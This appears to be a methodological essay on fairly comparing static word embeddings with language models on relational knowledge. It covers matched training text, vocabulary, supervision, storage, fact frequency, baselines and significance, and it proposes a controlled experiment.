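If two models learned from different texts, a difference caused by the texts can be mistaken for a difference between kinds of model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that even two releases of fastText static vectors, one trained on Wikipedia and one on web pages, relate differently to language models' predictions. The text may explain this, but the Wikipedia release also used skip-gram while the web release used CBOW, so the cause is unclear.

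Few studies have trained static vectors on the same text they used for a language model. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) comes close. It used Wikipedia to distil static vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained CBOW, skip-gram and a related method on the same text. The published GloVe vectors in that comparison were trained on about 650 times as much text. However, the text was matched only for the distillation, because the three language models had already been trained on other text, RoBERTa on far more of it. The paper's first set of tests also measures word similarity, which is a poor guide to relations.

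Henlein and Mehler tested how well static vectors distilled from BERT capture relations. The vectors scored 0.48 on rooms and 0.52 on parts, while fastText scored 0.70 and 0.61. Henlein and Mehler point out that their models differ greatly in size and training data, so we can't use these scores to rank the architectures.

For facts, Dufter and colleagues have the closest match, since both of their models learned largely from Wikipedia.

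Christoph and colleagues ran a strictly controlled comparison, though only of neural networks. They trained four architectures on identical text with the same tokenizer and training settings. At about 360 million parameters, their Llama scored 34.4% on BEAR, the balanced multiple-choice test of facts, and their GPT-2 scored 30.4%. Since two transformers of the same size can differ by 4 points when trained on the same text, a lead of that size over static vectors would be weak evidence about transformers in general. No published study appears to have added static vectors to such a set of models and tested all of them on relations.

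### Word coverage and answer options

Every model's score should come from the same questions, because the questions that static vectors can answer tend to be easier for all models. Barenholtz measured this by splitting the test names according to whether Wikipedia2Vec has an entity vector for them.

| R² | With entity vector | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, latitude | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B, latitude | 0.89 | 0.70 |
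| GloVe, year of death | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Comparing GloVe's score on the first group with Llama's score on all names would make GloVe look better than it is.

Two vocabularies of similar size can also cover a test very differently. Dufter and colleagues' fastText embeddings scored 27.5% on LAMA with mBERT's 110,000 multilingual tokens and 34.3% with 120,000 tokens chosen for English Wikipedia. They considered retraining BERT with another vocabulary too expensive. It is more practical to vary the static embeddings' vocabulary, as they did, and report the scores for all the vocabularies rather than only the highest.

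Both models should then rank the same list of candidates. The list should leave out the subject's own name, which made fastText miss some answers on LAMA. The test should also balance how often each answer is correct. On LAMA, guessing the five most common answers for each relation would include the right one 48% of the time, compared with 64% for BERT's top five and 67% for fastText's. When a few answers are this common, models have less room to show knowledge of individual subjects. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, dropped a relation between landmarks and continents because *Antarctica* was the answer in 74% of cases. BEAR uses every answer equally often, which has the advantage of keeping such a relation in the test.

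### Information about the relation, and supervision

A model that knows which relation the question concerns has an advantage over one that doesn't. A full comparison needs four runs.

| | Subject only | Subject and relation |
|---|---|---|
| Static vectors | find the nearest candidate | add a relation vector, then find the nearest candidate |
| Language model | put the name in a neutral sentence | put the name in a template that states the relation |

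Scores in the same column are comparable, but Dufter and colleagues' main result compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. They left relation vectors for static embeddings to future work, but they tested BERT without the relation by running it on bare names, averaging the hidden states and finding the nearest candidate. This did much worse than the templates at every layer, and the first two layers did best. The result doesn't show how much knowledge BERT holds without the relation, because hidden states for bare names are a poor source of static vectors, as Llama 3's BATS scores suggest.

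Unequal supervision alone can give one side the lead, as tuning did for the language models in the multiple-choice analogy tests. It can also favor static vectors. *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* (2022) studies how well a noun fits a role in an event, such as *cake* as the thing eaten. It justifies using static vectors partly by reporting "dismal" results from a preliminary trial with BERT, but that trial used only a few thousand training sentences. It also cites earlier work in which BERT was not necessarily better than well-tuned static vectors on words without context, which is a good reason to tune the static vectors properly.

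Equal supervision means giving both kinds of model the same labelled pairs, trying about the same number of settings for each, and choosing among those settings with the same held-out pairs. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* uses 70% of each relation's pairs to extract a vector, 10% to fine-tune it and 20% for testing. Researchers could apply the same split to offsets or linear maps between static vectors.

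### Dimension and storage

Longer vectors give a probe more weights to fit, so researchers should reduce all vectors to the same number of principal components before probing them. This does not equalize storage, which depends on the size of the whole model rather than the length of each word's vector.

Dufter and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers, so the size of their fastText tables is simply the vocabulary times 300.

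| Model | Calculation | Numbers stored | LAMA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, 250,000 entries | 250,000 × 300 | 75 million | 37.7 |
| fastText, 500,000 entries | 500,000 × 300 | 150 million | 39.9 |
| fastText, 1,000,000 entries | 1,000,000 × 300 | 300 million | 41.2 |
| The same, with letter sequences | 3,000,000 × 300 | 900 million | 41.2 |
| BERT-base | | about 110 million | 39.6 |

The fourth row adds the 2 million slots that fastText reserves by default for letter sequences. These are necessary during training and for unknown words. For a fixed vocabulary, one can add up the letter sequences for each word once and then discard them. The fairer count is therefore 300 million numbers, which is still 2.7 times as many as BERT-base has.

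With 110 million numbers, fastText could store about 367,000 entries. It would probably score between 37.7 and 39.9, level with BERT or slightly behind, so the million-entry model's small lead disappears when storage is equal.

Comparing BERT and fastText by how many numbers they store overlooks how differently they use those numbers. BERT uses most of its parameters on every question, and those parameters also have to handle grammar and everything else in its training text. fastText uses only about 46,000 numbers to choose among 151 single-token candidates.

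Storage can also be estimated in bits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on invented facts and estimated that they can hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. If the lower figure applied to BERT-base, the model could hold about 220 million bits. Choosing one of 151 answers takes log₂ 151 = 7.2 bits, so all 34,000 LAMA facts would need about 250,000 bits, or about 0.1% of that capacity. BERT's errors on LAMA are therefore unlikely to come from a lack of capacity. BERT may have seen the facts too rarely, or the templates may fail to bring them out. Neither source gives a figure for static vectors.

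Recent language models make the distinction between the two kinds of model less clear by including static tables of their own. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a module that looks up a fixed vector for the last few tokens and then adjusts it using the hidden state. *Lngram* (2026) tested a related module with the total number of parameters held equal. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the module raised the average on five benchmarks by 1.41 points. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) studies how much of the network a larger table can replace, partly through a quiz with a fixed set of candidate answers, such as 54 for capitals. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), such tables add capacity with almost no extra computation per token. Equal storage and equal computation are therefore separate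 controls, and a comparison should state which it uses.

### How often a fact must occur

A model's average score on a test depends on how often the test's facts appear in its training text. Christoph and colleagues drew two sets of 1,000 facts from BEAR. In one set, 80% of the facts had fewer than eight matching sentences in the training text, and in the other, 80% had eight or more. The same models scored much higher on the second set. If one model's training text covers a test better than another's, their averages will differ for this reason alone.

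Models differ in how many mentions they need to learn a fact. Solving Christoph and colleagues' formula for a 50% chance of a correct answer gives about 110 sentences for their most efficient model and about 840 for their least efficient one.

Merullo and colleagues found higher thresholds for a more demanding test, in which edits based on a linear map from subject to object had to produce the intended answer. They estimated maps like those of Hernandez and colleagues for 24 relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, and counted how often the subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. The edits worked more than 90% of the time on average once a relation's average count passed about 1,000 for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the OLMo model with 1 billion. Early versions of the OLMo models already had good maps for relations above the threshold,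 so the count seems to matter more than the stage of training.

A model can answer correctly well below these levels. Given five solved examples, the larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. Edits based on the linear map worked in only 44% of cases. A comparison that used only linear maps would therefore miss much of what the model knows about rare facts. Static vectors may have a similar weakness, since Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the vectors' linear structure also depended on frequency.

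The benefit of a larger model depends on how often a fact appears in the training text, but studies disagree about which facts benefit. *LMEnt* trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the same Wikipedia text. The larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, with little difference on rarer facts. Christoph and colleagues found that their larger models did better on rarer facts and no better on the most common ones. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "rarer", because Christoph and colleagues' group of rarer facts includes those found in up to 1,023 sentences. The studies also used different tests. *LMEnt* required the model to produce the answer, while Christoph and colleagues used BEAR, which gives credit for picking the best of several options and so is more likely to detect weak knowledge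 of a rare fact.

Other studies confirm the broad pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency predicted recall in an OLMo model across languages, and that the correlation appeared early in training. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality among 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families.

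A fair comparison should count how often each test fact's subject and object occur together, and report scores for rare and common facts separately. It can also leave out facts that neither model had a reasonable chance to learn. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only facts whose subject and object occurred together at least ten times. Of BEAR's 7,731 facts, 3,221 qualified in Wikipedia but only 601 in their sample of another corpus.

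The counting method matters too. Searching for names and aliases as strings can't distinguish the city of Buffalo from the football team or the animal. In *LMEnt*'s test, one such search was only 27% precise when it returned many passages, while searching by annotated entity kept precision above 97%.

### Baselines to report every time

Five simple baselines show how much of a score could come from something other than knowledge of the fact.

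| Baseline | How to compute it | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | always give the relation's most common answer | skewed answers |
| Subject hidden | replace the subject with a blank or a neutral word | default answers that the template suggests |
| Relation hidden | give only the subject | answers that fit any question about the subject |
| Word association | rank candidates by how often they occur with the subject | facts that co-occurrence alone gives away |
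| Random vectors | train the same probe on arbitrary vectors of the same length | what the probe learns by itself |

Some researchers subtract the subject-hidden result instead of only reporting it. Henlein and Mehler did this by comparing a word's probability after the real object with its probability after a neutral substitute. The correction raised GPT-J's score for naming objects for a given room from 0.32 to 0.42, but lowered its score for naming an object's room from 0.56 to 0.41. A word's general likelihood may carry useful information in one direction and not the other, so reporting scores with and without the correction is safer.

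The word-association baseline matters because association predicts much of what language models do. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases*, three simple measures explained over half of the variance in the models' word predictions at almost every stage of training: a word's frequency, its probability after the preceding few words, and its similarity to the context as measured with static vectors.

Probes on hidden states can also use random removal as a control. Barenholtz subtracted from Llama's hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from static vectors, and the R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions changed almost nothing, so the drop came from the specific information that Llama shares with the static vectors. Adding static vectors to the hidden states raised R² by at most 0.01, so Llama already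 contained almost everything in them that the probe could use. An untrained network is another useful control, and *LMEnt* includes one with a billion parameters.

### The main studies against the controls

"Close" in the table means that the models' training texts were similar but not identical.

| Study | Same text | Same answer options | Same relation information | Same supervision | Same size |
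|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouraoui and colleagues, word pairs | no | yes | partly | no | no |
| Vulić and colleagues, lexical relations | close | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dufter and colleagues, LAMA | close | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ushio and colleagues, tuned analogies | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Henlein and Mehler, with classifiers | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mahajan and colleagues, BATS | no | no | yes | partly | no |
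| Barenholtz, places and dates | no | does not apply | yes | yes | dimension only |

No study has a "yes" in every applicable column. Vulić and colleagues come closest, but BERT's vectors are longer than fastText's. Dufter and colleagues match almost everything except the information about the relation, which favoured BERT, and storage, which favoured the largest fastText model. Because these two differences favour different models, a near tie is hard to interpret.

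None of these studies appears to have sorted its results by how often each fact occurs in the training text.

### How large a gap means anything

A test samples relations as well as facts, and models differ more on some relations than on others. Suppose that the difference between fastText and BERT varies across LAMA's 41 relations with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is an assumed figure, but a plausible one given how unevenly models do on different relations. The standard error of the average difference is then

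15 / √41 = 2.3 points.

FastText's lead of 1.6 points is less than one standard error. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +6, so either model could be better. With the same spread, a test would need about 350 relations for a 1.6-point gap to reach two standard errors.

Treating the 34,000 questions as independent would instead make the lead of 1.6 points look decisive, since the standard error would be only 0.3 points if exactly one of the two models were right on 40% of them. That calculation is reasonable for a claim about these 41 relations and these exact templates. Generalizing to relational knowledge as a whole adds uncertainty about how the models would compare on other relations, which more questions about the same 41 would hardly reduce.

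Larger gaps pass this check. With BERT's own vocabulary, fastText trailed by 12.7 points, or more than five standard errors. When Dufter and colleagues removed the questions with the most common answers, fastText led by 6.8 points, or nearly three standard errors, although the spread across relations may differ on those questions. This second result deserves more attention than the overall lead.

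Barenholtz handled the same problem by resampling whole countries and centuries instead of single names. The 95% interval for the difference in coordinate R² between the entity vectors and Pythia ran from −0.09 to 0.05. The interval for Llama's lead over the entity vectors ran from 0.07 to 0.24, so the choice of countries is unlikely to explain that lead.

### An experiment that would meet the controls

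Most of the materials for a well-controlled experiment already exist. *LMEnt* provides 12 language models and their complete training text, 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia in which each mention of an entity is labeled with the entity it refers to. These labels were not included in the models' training input. Dufter has released the code for the fastText comparison.

1. Train word vectors on exactly the text that the language models read. Train entity vectors on it too, by adding each marked entity's identifier to the text as an extra word.
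2. Match storage. With 300 numbers per entry, a table of about 570,000 entries equals the model with 170 million parameters, and one of 3.3 million entries equals the model with a billion.
3. Test all the models on BEAR's balanced facts, with the same candidates. Keep the facts whose subject and object share at least ten passages, and group them by frequency.
4. Pick eight example pairs for each relation that are not in the test. Average their offsets into a relation vector for the static embeddings, and give the language model the same pairs as solved examples. Run both kinds of model without the examples as well.
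5. Report the five baselines, and resample whole relations to get the intervals.

BEAR alone wouldn't show whether a model tells two relations of the same subject apart. For that, the experiment needs mirrored subjects, which Wikidata could supply. Suppose that Ann was born in London and died in Paris, while Ben was born in Paris and died in London. Let s be a person's vector, r the vector for a relation, and L and P the vectors for London and Paris, both of length 1. The static method prefers London when

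(s + r) · (L − P) > 0.

To get Ann right, this must hold for the birth relation and fail for the death relation. Subtracting one condition from the other removes s and leaves

(r(birth) − r(death)) · (L − P) > 0.

The same quantity must be negative to get Ben right. A method that adds a relation vector can therefore get at most one of the two people completely right, however good its vectors are, a limit that language models don't have. A method without a relation vector gets neither person completely right.

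Three views of what language models learn lead to different predictions.

| View | Language model against word vectors | Against entity vectors | Mirrored subjects fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It mostly recalls associations | about equal once names are whole | about equal | half at most |
| It mainly builds better representations of names | ahead, most of all on split names | about equal | half at most |
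| It stores separate facts for each relation | ahead | ahead | well over half |

The entity vectors have one advantage, since marks in the text identify each entity. If the language model still beat them at equal storage, the case for the third view would be strong. A tie would be harder to interpret, because the vectors' advantage might have offset a real difference.

A static method with a full linear map for each relation could also get both mirrored subjects right. Eight pairs are far too few to learn such a map, so a further run should use several hundred and fit the same kind of map to the language model's hidden states. If both maps did equally well, the static vectors would contain the relation-specific information too, and the language model's main advantage would be using it without a separately trained map.

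The main limitation is the size of the models. *LMEnt*'s models answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly in a test dominated by rare facts, but 66% when the subject and answer often occurred together. The mirrored subjects would therefore have to be well-known people, because the language model might not know the facts about obscure ones. With BEAR's 60 relations and the same assumed spread of 15 points, gaps smaller than about 4 points would be inconclusive.

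Researchers could extend the test to the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, whose training text is also public. The frequency counts are feasible, since Merullo and colleagues counted how often about 10,000 names appear in its 2 trillion tokens in roughly a day on 900 processors. Training static vectors on that much text would take far more computation, but a co-occurrence table limited to the names in the test could replace them.
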